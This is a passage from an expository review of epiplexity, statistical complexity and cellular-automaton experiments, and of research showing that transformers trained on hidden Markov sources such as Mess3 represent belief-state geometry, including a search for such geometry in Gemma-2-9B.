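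Statistical complexity and epiplexity are both meant to measure structure, but they can rank two sources in opposite orders. One source draws each word independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, with irregular frequencies. Past words don't help predict the next one, so there is one causal state and $C = 0$. A good program still has to contain a long table of word frequencies, which gives the source substantial epiplexity. Another source endlessly repeats a 1 followed by 999,999 zeros. A predictor has to track its position among a million possibilities, so $C$ is about 20 bits, but the epiplexity is small because the program is very short.

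Statistical complexity measures how much information a predictor holds in memory while it runs, which in a neural network corresponds most closely to the activations. Epiplexity measures the length of the predictor's instructions, which correspond most closely to the weights. Causal states are therefore the more natural basis for predicting a network's internal representations, while epiplexity is better suited to predicting how much the network learns in total.

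### Random to anyone without the seed

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer output of $n$ bits. A generator is cryptographically secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its output from true coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

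For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator satisfies

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}} \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Almost all of the output counts as random and almost none as structure. By the older measures, it contains very little information of any kind. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because only the seed is uncertain. The Kolmogorov complexity is about as small, even with a time limit, because the generator is itself a fast program that prints the output once it has the seed.

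The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. A fast program that encoded the generator's output in noticeably fewer than $n$ bits on average would have to assign unusually high probability to the strings the generator tends to produce. Probabilities add up to one, so it could do this for only a small fraction of all strings, and a truly random string would rarely be among them. Running the program on a string and checking for a high probability would then distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which by definition no fast algorithm can do. A trivial program that assigns every string the same probability already achieves a total description length of $n + c$, so a longer program can improve on it by almost nothing.

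Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Under a closely related assumption, Finzi and colleagues also prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$. They acknowledge that this bound is far below the growth they see in some natural data. The proof does not show how to identify these sources. The evidence that real datasets have high epiplexity therefore comes from measurement, not from the theorems.

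Finzi and colleagues show that the simpler approach of adding a time limit to sophistication, the older measure of structure in a single string, fails. A short program that runs any other program and stops it at the time limit can serve as the "structure" of every string, so every string gets the same low score.

### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead. They measure the information that training adds to a network. Counting all the weights would greatly overstate how much the network has learned, because a large network has many weights even before training.

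The simpler of their two methods is the prequential estimate. Imagine sending the training data to someone who has an identical untrained network. You encode the first token using the network's current probabilities, and both of you train on that token. You then do the same with the next one. The total cost is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the network trains on the token in question. At the end, the receiver has both the data and a trained network. To estimate the network's share of the cost, subtract what the same data would cost to encode with the finished network:

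$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th training token, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that token, and $P_M$ is the finished network. On a graph of loss against training tokens, this quantity is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

Suppose we train small networks on 5,000 symbols from each of three binary sources. One is a fair coin, one alternates between 0 and 1, and one follows complicated rules with some randomness. The table gives invented average losses, in bits per symbol, for each successive block of 1,000 symbols.

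| Source | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final loss | Area above final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Trivial | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50 bits |
| Structured | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 800 bits |

For the structured source, the excess losses are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.80. Multiplying by 1,000 symbols gives 800 bits. The coin's loss never falls, and the alternating source's loss falls almost at once, so the excess losses for both add up to little. The estimates of time-bounded entropy are the bits needed to encode another 5,000 symbols with the finished networks: 5,000 for the coin, 0 for the alternating source and 3,000 for the structured source. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026)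 uses the same contrast to choose training data that are challenging but still predictable.

The full procedure repeats this for networks of many sizes and keeps the one with the lowest combined cost that fits the budget. Training a network with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and applying it to a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens takes about $2N\mathcal{D}$ more, so the constraint is

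$$6ND + 2N\mathcal{D} \le T$$

The area resembles the sum that defines excess entropy, which also adds up the uncertainty above a final level. In that sum, the observer already knows the source's probabilities and becomes less uncertain with a longer context, whereas here the observer does not know the rules at first and becomes less uncertain with more training. The area is closer to the predictive information of Bialek and colleagues. If the loss above its floor falls as $1/\sqrt{D}$, the area grows as $\sqrt{D}$, the same rate as in their example of learning a smooth curve.

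Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the prequential estimate is not rigorous. First, the code length of the data with the network and the code length of the data alone are both upper bounds on the true values, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. Second, the argument shows only that a program of roughly the estimated length exists, and that program might take far longer to run than the budget allows. In practice, a badly chosen learning rate can also make the loss fall slowly and so enlarge the area, even though the data are the same.

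The requential estimate avoids both theoretical problems. It uses a second network, the student, which trains on artificial samples from a teacher. The teacher is usually a series of snapshots of a network training on the real data. Each sample costs only as many bits as it takes to correct the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$|P_{\text{req}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \mathrm{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{student}}\right)$$

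The KL divergence is the average number of bits wasted by encoding the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. In *Requential Coding* (2026), the student generates candidate samples, the teacher accepts one, and the code records only which one. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training exactly, so the result is an explicit program with a known running time. Its length does not depend on the number of weights or on how random the data are.

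Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly, especially datasets of the same kind. They recommend the prequential method for rough rankings because the requential method is two to ten times slower. Even the requential estimate applies only to transformers trained in a particular way, so a much shorter program of some other type could exist.

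### Three short rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. A cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can take eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. A rule's number, written in binary, lists its eight outputs.

Stephen Wolfram sorted these automata into four classes by the patterns they produce from random starting rows. In class I, every cell soon settles to the same value. Class II automata settle into stable or repeating patterns. Class III automata keep producing patterns that look random. Class IV automata mix order and disorder, with small patterns called gliders that travel along the row and interact when they collide.

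Finzi and colleagues measured one rule from each of classes II, III and IV. They started each automaton from a random row of 64 cells and ran it for 1,000 steps to remove early, temporary patterns. They then trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps later and calculated requential estimates for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Class | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
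|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite value to its left neighbour | II | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes the opposite value to its left neighbour if it or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour | III | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | IV | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the pattern moves one place to the right and flips at every step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the network only has to learn to copy each cell from 48 places away. The loss quickly fell to its minimum. The loss never improved with rule 30, while with rule 54 it kept falling slowly as Finzi and colleagues used more computation.

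All three rules are deterministic and equally short. An observer with unlimited time could apply any of them 48 times and predict the final row perfectly, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the starting row is zero. The two time-bounded measures together clearly separate the three rules on this task, which measures that ignore computing time can't do. But one rule per class is too small a sample to show that Wolfram's class reliably predicts epiplexity. The result also depends on how far ahead the network has to predict. In another experiment, with only four steps of rule 30, the networks did learn to predict the output.

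### Learning more than the generator contains

Finzi and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from data than the process that produced the data contains. They use an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story, a reader has to work it out from the clues. The writer may have chosen the murderer first and then added clues, without ever making that inference.

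They made this measurable in an experiment with four steps of rule 30. The automaton had 32 cells, and the network had to predict the final row from a starting row with its first $h$ cells missing, where $h$ ranged from 0 to 5. The generator still needed only the rule and an instruction to delete those cells, but the network had to infer them from the part of the final row it had already seen.

The loss fell to $h$ bits per row, which is the minimum when there are $2^h$ equally likely ways to fill the gap. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, and the measured epiplexity also rose. These results fit a strategy of trying every possible way to fill the gap and eliminating those that contradict the output so far. But the evidence comes from losses and the computation used in training, and doesn't directly show that the network contained such a procedure.

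The other experiment used a Markov chain, a source in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols and its own random table of probabilities. The network's input was this table with the entries for $h$ symbols missing, followed by 512 symbols from the chain. For a symbol still in the table, the network could look up the right probabilities. For a missing one, it had to estimate them from what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. An induction head does something similar when it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token.

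When only some of the table's entries were missing, the final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that both looks up probabilities and estimates them. The network learned to look them up first and to estimate them later in training. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the table was complete or entirely missing, because either extreme requires only one of the two methods. The generator only looks up probabilities and draws symbols, without estimating anything. Finzi and colleagues found a similar increase in epiplexity when they placed the final position of a chess game before its moves.

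A gap between generating and predicting was already known. The simple nondeterministic source has a finite number of hidden states but infinitely many causal states, even for an observer with unlimited time. Predicting it therefore takes more memory than generating it, but the program that counts the 0s is still short. A time limit can also make the program longer, because trying every possibility becomes too slow and the learner needs shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator, but they have not proved this.

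This is a serious problem for using the rules that generated a model's data to forecast what the model will learn. In the Markov chain experiment, a list of the generator's operations would have included the table lookup but not the estimation. The rise in epiplexity indicates that the mixed cases involve more structure, but not what the additional structure does. Finzi and colleagues could identify that structure because they knew the task well enough to calculate the loss each method would achieve.

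### When more computation means less structure

Epiplexity usually grows with the computing budget, because a larger network trained for longer can find more regularities. Finzi and colleagues constructed an exception with rule 54. They trained some transformers to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly. They trained others to write out the row after every 4 steps, sixteen rows in total, so that these could repeat a simpler calculation. The extra rows counted towards both the running time and the length of the code. Versions that wrote out only two, four or eight rows had no advantage over direct prediction.

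At small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shortest total code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues propose that the direct networks lacked the computation to apply the short rule again and again, so they had to learn more and more about gliders and their collisions instead. A network with enough computation could simply apply the rule. As in the hidden-cell experiment, they infer these strategies from performance and do not examine the networks' internal workings.

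They describe this as emergence, in the sense that simple rules produce patterns which a limited observer has to learn separately. The drop occurred because a different kind of network became the best choice at a larger budget, not because a single network changed its method or suddenly gained an ability during training.

Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon. In principle, someone with enough computing power might model text or images by simulating the physics of the world that produced them, but this would take far more computation than any real observer has. They expect that, within realistic limits, more computation will keep revealing more structure in natural data.

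### Epiplexity as a forecast

Epiplexity depends on the observer, so a dataset has no single epiplexity value. A forecast has to specify a computing budget and, in practice, a type of network. Published formulas for how loss falls with model size and data can sometimes replace the training that an estimate normally requires, but those formulas come from earlier training runs on the same kind of data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimation method naturally gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that a network could train on directly.

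A small network can make the estimate practical to compute. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied the prequential method to 26 programs that generate synthetic training data, using a new network of 0.69 million weights for each. It compared the results with the prediction error on Wikipedia text of models pretrained on each program's output and then fine-tuned. Programs with more epiplexity tended to give lower error (rank correlation −0.64). The small network's final loss, which estimates the time-bounded entropy, had almost no correlation with the error (−0.08).

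The estimate was less useful for choosing between similar programs. *PRECOCIAL* used an automated search to improve its programs over several rounds. In two of the three searches aimed at Wikipedia text, a program from round 5 had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to lower error. A developer could perhaps use the estimate to rule out poor sources of data, but not to choose the best from a shortlist.

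Extrapolating from small networks to large ones is also risky. Someone who measured rule 54 only at small budgets would see epiplexity rise and would probably predict that it would keep rising. In their general argument for steady growth, Finzi and colleagues assume that larger models and more data bring smoothly diminishing returns. They warn that this may not hold where performance suddenly improves beyond some level of computation, which is where a forecast of new abilities would be most valuable.

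## Hidden Markov experiments that predict internal geometry

Epiplexity estimates how much a network learns, but not how the network arranges what it learns. To predict the arrangement, some researchers train small transformers on hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. The researchers choose the rules of the hidden Markov model, so they can calculate what an ideal observer would know after any sequence of tokens. They then look for the same knowledge in the transformer's activations.

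### Belief updating in Mess3

Many of these experiments use a source called Mess3, which comes from *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017). Mess3 has three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3, and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

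*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiment on transformers, which used $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. With these settings, the source usually stays in the same state and usually emits the matching token.

An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can give each state a probability. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. To update them, the observer needs one matrix per token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits that token:

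$$T^{(A)} = \frac{1}{100}\begin{pmatrix} 76.5 & 0.375 & 0.375 \\ 4.25 & 6.75 & 0.375 \\ 4.25 & 0.375 & 6.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$T^{(B)} = \frac{1}{100}\begin{pmatrix} 6.75 & 4.25 & 0.375 \\ 0.375 & 76.5 & 0.375 \\ 0.375 & 4.25 & 6.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$T^{(C)} = \frac{1}{100}\begin{pmatrix} 6.75 & 0.375 & 4.25 \\ 0.375 & 6.75 & 4.25 \\ 0.375 & 0.375 & 76.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers inside the brackets are percentages. The top left entry of the first matrix, for example, is 76.5%, which is the probability of staying in state 1 (0.9) times the probability of then emitting an A (0.85). If the belief is a row of three numbers $\eta$, the new belief after token $z$ is

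$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the three numbers above it. Dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Before the first token, the observer has no reason to prefer any state, so the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is an A, multiplying the belief by $T^{(A)}$ gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025). These entries sum to 1/3, the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by that sum gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

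If the next token is a B, multiplying by $T^{(B)}$ gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and dividing by the sum gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2, but state 1 is still quite likely because the source rarely changes state and the B may have been a mismatched token. Recent tokens count for more than older ones, so the order B, A would have swapped the first two probabilities.

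### How the reachable beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre is the starting belief. Observing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle that reaches almost to the first corner. An observer who was certain of state 1 ends up at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), and one who was certain of state 2 ends up at (0.374, 0.593, 0.033). Observing a B or a C moves the points towards the other corners in the same way.

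After one token, every possible belief lies in one of three smaller triangles. After two tokens it lies in one of nine still smaller ones, and after $n$ tokens in one of $3^n$, some of which overlap. The beliefs an observer can reach after long sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The copies are somewhat distorted because the update divides by a different number at each point.

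This calculation uses only the three matrices, so anyone can make the prediction before training a neural network. For a transformer that sees one to ten tokens at a time, there are 88,572 possible inputs, and each has an exact position in the triangle.

### Recovering the shape from a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-number residual stream to predict the next Mess3 token. They then ran it on every possible input and recorded the activations in the last layer. For each input $i$ they had an activation vector $a_i$ and the correct belief $b_i$, and they used linear regression to choose the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimised

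$$\sum_i \left\lVert b_i - (W a_i + c)\right\rVert^2$$

When plotted in the triangle, the values of $W a_i + c$ closely reproduced the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 input variables might be flexible enough to produce almost any pattern, so the researchers ran several controls. They shuffled the beliefs among the token sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection to the tokens. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, and the error hardly changed. When they repeated the analysis at several points during training, the fractal emerged gradually and the error fell along with the prediction loss.

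The result is a little less surprising than the picture makes it look. The fractal is a property of the three belief probabilities themselves, so it will appear for any network whose activations give those probabilities as weighted sums. In Mess3, the belief is also a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that linearly represented only its next-token probabilities would show the same fractal.

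To separate the two possibilities, Shai and colleagues used the source built from triples, each consisting of two fair coin tosses followed by a symbol that shows whether they differ. An observer of this source can hold 36 beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of these beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. If the transformer represented only those probabilities, its activations should be the same for beliefs that share them.

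Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of each pair of beliefs. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between the next-symbol probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer therefore kept information that would matter only for later symbols, such as the result of the first toss, even though it could have looked back at the toss when needed.

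However, no single layer contained the whole geometry for this source, and the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues suggest that the last layer can discard a distinction that doesn't affect the next token. They had found the Mess3 fractal in the last layer because every distinction in Mess3 does affect the next token.

The mathematics does not require the representation of beliefs to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein constructed by hand, which solves the triples task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So the theory predicts the shape, but experiments are needed to show that training leads to a linear version of it.

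### Where statistical complexity becomes infinite

The experiments succeed because the prediction uses the full set of belief states. No single number that summarises a source would have been enough. Mess3 is an extreme example because it has infinitely many causal states despite having only three hidden states. Each belief an observer can hold after a long sequence implies different probabilities for the next token, so each is a separate causal state.

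A source can have infinitely many causal states and still have finite statistical complexity. The simple nondeterministic source has one causal state for each possible count of 0s, but high counts are so rare that its statistical complexity is only about 2.7 bits. In Mess3, by contrast, the beliefs are uncountable (no list could include them all), and their probability is spread across the fractal. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, point out that statistical complexity diverges for sources of this kind. Marzen and Crutchfield had already used Mess3 to illustrate the divergence, and they consider such sources more typical than those with finite statistical complexity.

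Excess entropy stays small. Marzen and Crutchfield note that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of hidden states, which for Mess3 is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. For the source built from triples, the future always reveals the current state, so the excess entropy equals the statistical complexity, at about 2.25 bits (a little more than the rounded figure of 2 bits given earlier). The two measures therefore rank the sources in these experiments in opposite orders:

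| Source | Hidden states | Excess entropy (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) | Where the belief geometry appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Across all layers together |
| Mess3 | 3 | Below 1.585 | Infinite | In the last layer |

No one could have predicted either geometry from these numbers alone. A reader who treated statistical complexity as the literal amount of memory a network needs might even have expected a small transformer to fail on Mess3.

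The transformer can succeed because it needs only an approximation. Suppose we divide the triangle into small cells of width $\epsilon$ and treat all the beliefs in a cell as the same. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that the predictive information lost in this way shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the number of occupied cells grows as

$$N \sim \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{D}$$

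where $D$ is the box-counting dimension of the fractal. They estimated $D$ at about 1.8 for Mess3 with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Halving the width of the cells then multiplies their number by about 3.5. Each level of accuracy needs only a finite number of cells, and the memory becomes infinite only for perfect prediction.

Jurgens and Crutchfield propose a related dimension to replace statistical complexity in such cases. It measures how fast the entropy of the occupied cells grows as the cells shrink, and it can't exceed 2 for a source with three hidden states. Researchers can therefore use it to compare sources whose statistical complexity is infinite. But fractals that look quite different can have the same dimension.

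A simple source can produce an infinite set of beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state hidden Markov model whose beliefs form an infinite fractal, although its output is a series of fair coin flips. Every belief gives the same probabilities for future outputs, so the statistical complexity is zero. Mess3 also has zero statistical complexity if $x$ or $\alpha$ is exactly 1/3. At any other values, different beliefs give different next-token probabilities.

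Many different hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so we need a reason to expect one model's beliefs in a network rather than another's. Shai and colleagues argue that every source has a standard geometry, based on its probabilities for all possible futures, which corresponds to the smallest model that generates the same sequences. They expect training to lead to this geometry because a network sees only the sequences.

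### How attention changes the calculation

Exact belief updating goes one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead combines information from all available positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a single-layer transformer could use attention heads to carry out a step-by-step calculation.

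They proposed that attention computes a simplified belief. It starts from the belief before any tokens, $\pi$, and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\right]$$

Here $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each correction is what an observer would conclude from that token alone. In Mess3, the correction from a token $n$ steps back is multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$, which shrinks it because the source may have changed state since then.

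With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, exact updating gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) after an A and then a B, while the additive rule gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The gap is larger after a long run of As, when exact updating settles at a probability of 0.818 for state 1 but the additive rule reaches 0.926. The additive rule goes higher because it counts every A as independent evidence, although most of the As come from a single stay in one state.

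The activations after the attention step formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the additive rule. The multilayer perceptron then reshaped it to match the exact beliefs. As the equation requires, the attention weights depended very little on which tokens were present and fell with distance roughly as $(1-3x)^n$. The match was good for $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and gradually got worse outside that range.

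Some of this is description rather than forecasting by the standards set out earlier. Piotrowski and colleagues adopted their equation partly because they had seen how the weights decayed in trained models, and then derived the rest of the attention pattern from it. The equation gave the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions, and the researchers don't yet know why.

Piotrowski and colleagues' result about the number of attention heads is closer to a real prediction. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the source is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay where it is, and $1-3x$ is negative. An A one step ago is then evidence against state 1, an A two steps ago is evidence for it, and so on. A single head can't alternate like this because attention weights are never negative. They found that transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry for such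 sources and predicted less well, and that adding a second head solved the problem. The number of heads the model needed depended on both the data and the architecture, so no measure of the data alone would have been enough to determine it.

### Ten times and a hundred times more training

The transformer's representation is also only close to the ideal. Longer training brought it closer in one study, though it isn't obvious that this always happens. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 transformers and trained each for 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. In all of them, the error in reading the beliefs from the last layer and the prediction loss above the theoretical minimum fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. The fractal also became sharper in plots of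 the activations.

Farrugia-Roberts then trained one more transformer for 100 million steps. Its error kept falling for about the first 30 million steps, but later rose as the transformer moved away from the exact beliefs, and then seemed to level off.

One possible explanation is that a transformer of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs, so it approaches a slightly different arrangement that it can represent. It may pass close to the exact one on the way. Similarly, if a point moves along a line from 10 to 0, its distance from 1 falls from 9 to 0 and then rises to 1, although the point never changes direction.

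Farrugia-Roberts worked out this explanation at about 50 million steps, after the error had changed direction, and correctly predicted that it would later level off. However, a simple version of the explanation did not match the measurements even when fitted to them, and the evidence comes from a single run. If the explanation is right, the ideal beliefs describe a model best at some point during training, and even unlimited training would leave a small difference between the two.

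### Sources with several parts

Real data have many hidden variables, such as a text's topic, its language and its author's mood. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a source with five independent parts. Three were Mess3 sources and two were Bloch Walk sources, another type that also needs a list of three numbers to describe an observer's knowledge. At each step, the researchers combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the tokens indicated that the source had parts.

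An observer could track this source in two ways. The joint representation has a probability for every combination of the parts' states, $3^5 = 243$ in total. Because these probabilities must add up to one, they vary in 242 dimensions. The factored representation keeps a separate belief about each part, with two dimensions each, so it needs only ten. As long as the parts are independent, the factored representation loses no information, because multiplying the parts' probabilities recovers the joint ones.

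The transformers learned the factored version. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint beliefs would need only 135 dimensions to reach 95%, so 135 is the right comparison rather than 242. Each part had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. Shai and colleagues obtained similar results when each part depended on the ones before it, as long as the parts were independent once the tokens were known.

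The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation. Larger models with 480 dimensions provide more convincing evidence because they had plenty of room for the joint representation and still learned the factored one. Ordinary recurrent networks also gave results closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, although less clearly as they got larger.

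The team then tested sources for which factoring reduces accuracy. With probability $\varepsilon$, they replaced a token with one chosen at random. This links the observer's beliefs about the source's five parts, because a token from the source carries information about all of them and a random token carries none. Evidence that a token was misleading about one part therefore makes it less reliable about the other four. A model that keeps separate beliefs about each part can't represent this link, so it predicts less accurately than it could.

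At every level of noise, the transformers' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when $\varepsilon$ was small, but when it was larger, they later expanded into more dimensions and the models recovered some of the lost accuracy. The structure of the ideal predictor was therefore a poor guide to the models' representations early in training. A good forecast would have had to include the models' tendency to factor, which Shai and colleagues discovered by training them.

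### Sources that interact

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to sources that influence each other. They connected two simulated agents in a loop, so that each agent's output became the other's input, and trained transformers on the combined sequence. They proved that an observer can track the two agents separately without loss if the starting beliefs about them are independent and the observer sees everything they exchange. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both agents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

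Earlier experiments had shown only that the beliefs were present, and Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether the model used them. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by taking the transformer's belief about one agent from a different sequence and inserting it into the corresponding subspace. If the model used that subspace, its output should change to the prediction that fits the inserted belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and this target, but it did not work well for every pair of agents they tried.

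They also tested how the representation grows with the number of agents, using a game of telephone in which a central hub passed each agent's output to the next agent. With $N$ agents based on Mess3, the factored representation has $8N$ dimensions and the joint one has $9^N - 1$, which is 40 compared with 59,048 for five agents. With three to five agents, the transformers used the number of dimensions predicted by the factored representation, to within one.

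The last experiment matters for measuring dataset complexity because removing data made the beliefs harder to represent. Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's outputs from the training data, and an observer who misses part of the exchange can no longer track the agents separately. The ideal beliefs therefore went from 8 dimensions to about 22. In the trained transformers, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation rose from an average of 16 to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the models trained on the full data used about twice as many dimensions as it required.

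Another of their theorems shows that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in a loop, often in several ways. No one yet knows which description a transformer will adopt, so the theory doesn't always predict a single geometry.

### A search in Gemma-2-9B

All of these experiments used small transformers and artificial sources. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about nine billion weights. Since nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, Levinson had to start from the model's activations.

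Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a list. The list for layer 20 of Gemma had 16,384 features. Levinson grouped features that seemed to describe the same small subspace, then tested whether each group's activity filled a triangle or its equivalent with more corners. Thirteen groups looked promising. In one, the three corners seemed to correspond to text in the first, second and third person.

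But a group of features can form a triangle without representing a belief about three possibilities. Each feature might respond to a different range of some property of the text, and together they might cover a region with three corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. The position in the triangle should predict the next token better than the best single feature does if it represents a belief, but no better if the triangle is a tiling artifact.

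Five of the thirteen groups passed this test near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and two of those passed in both places. For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random. Only three random groups looked enough like triangles to test, and none passed.

Levinson treats as the central result that five real groups passed and no random groups did, but three random groups are too few for a strong comparison. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the real groups about 29% of the time. The test also compares two or more coordinates with a single feature, so several features that carry different information could pass together without representing a belief. Levinson acknowledges this possibility for the group with the clearest result.

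The evidence from interventions is mixed. Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The group for grammatical person had the highest score, 0.419, and was the only one to do well on both prediction and intervention. But its second-person corner was so unclear that the judge could rarely recognise it even in unaltered text, and its advantage in prediction disappeared away from the corners. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, overlapping with the scores of most real groups.

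Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on a five-part source like the one described above, where the true beliefs are known. With the best settings, the method found all five parts but matched the true beliefs only moderately, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. It could therefore miss belief geometry in Gemma or recover it only approximately. Even a clear success would not have been a forecast, because nobody derived the triangle for grammatical person from Gemma's training data.

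### Text without a known generator

No one can write down matrices for English like those of Mess3. English may not even have a definite set of hidden states, and if it doesn't, there may be no belief geometry to predict.

Shai and colleagues reply that any collection of token sequences can be described as the output of a hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states and rules that change over time. Correctly nested brackets, for instance, would need infinitely many hidden states, one for each depth of nesting. An ideal predictor of any source also has causal states, whether or not a hidden Markov model produced the data, so the geometry exists for English too.

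This answers whether the geometry exists, but doesn't help anyone calculate it. Shai and colleagues accept that the exact beliefs become impossible to compute as the source and context grow. For realistic data, the beliefs would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what information it would keep.

The factoring results partly address the problem of size. If a model tracks many small beliefs separately, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of parts, and researchers might be able to find and study one part at a time. Shai and colleagues (2026) argue that large models are under extreme pressure to factor because otherwise they could hardly fit the structure of their training data into the residual stream. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from small models and from sources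 that the researchers built out of parts.

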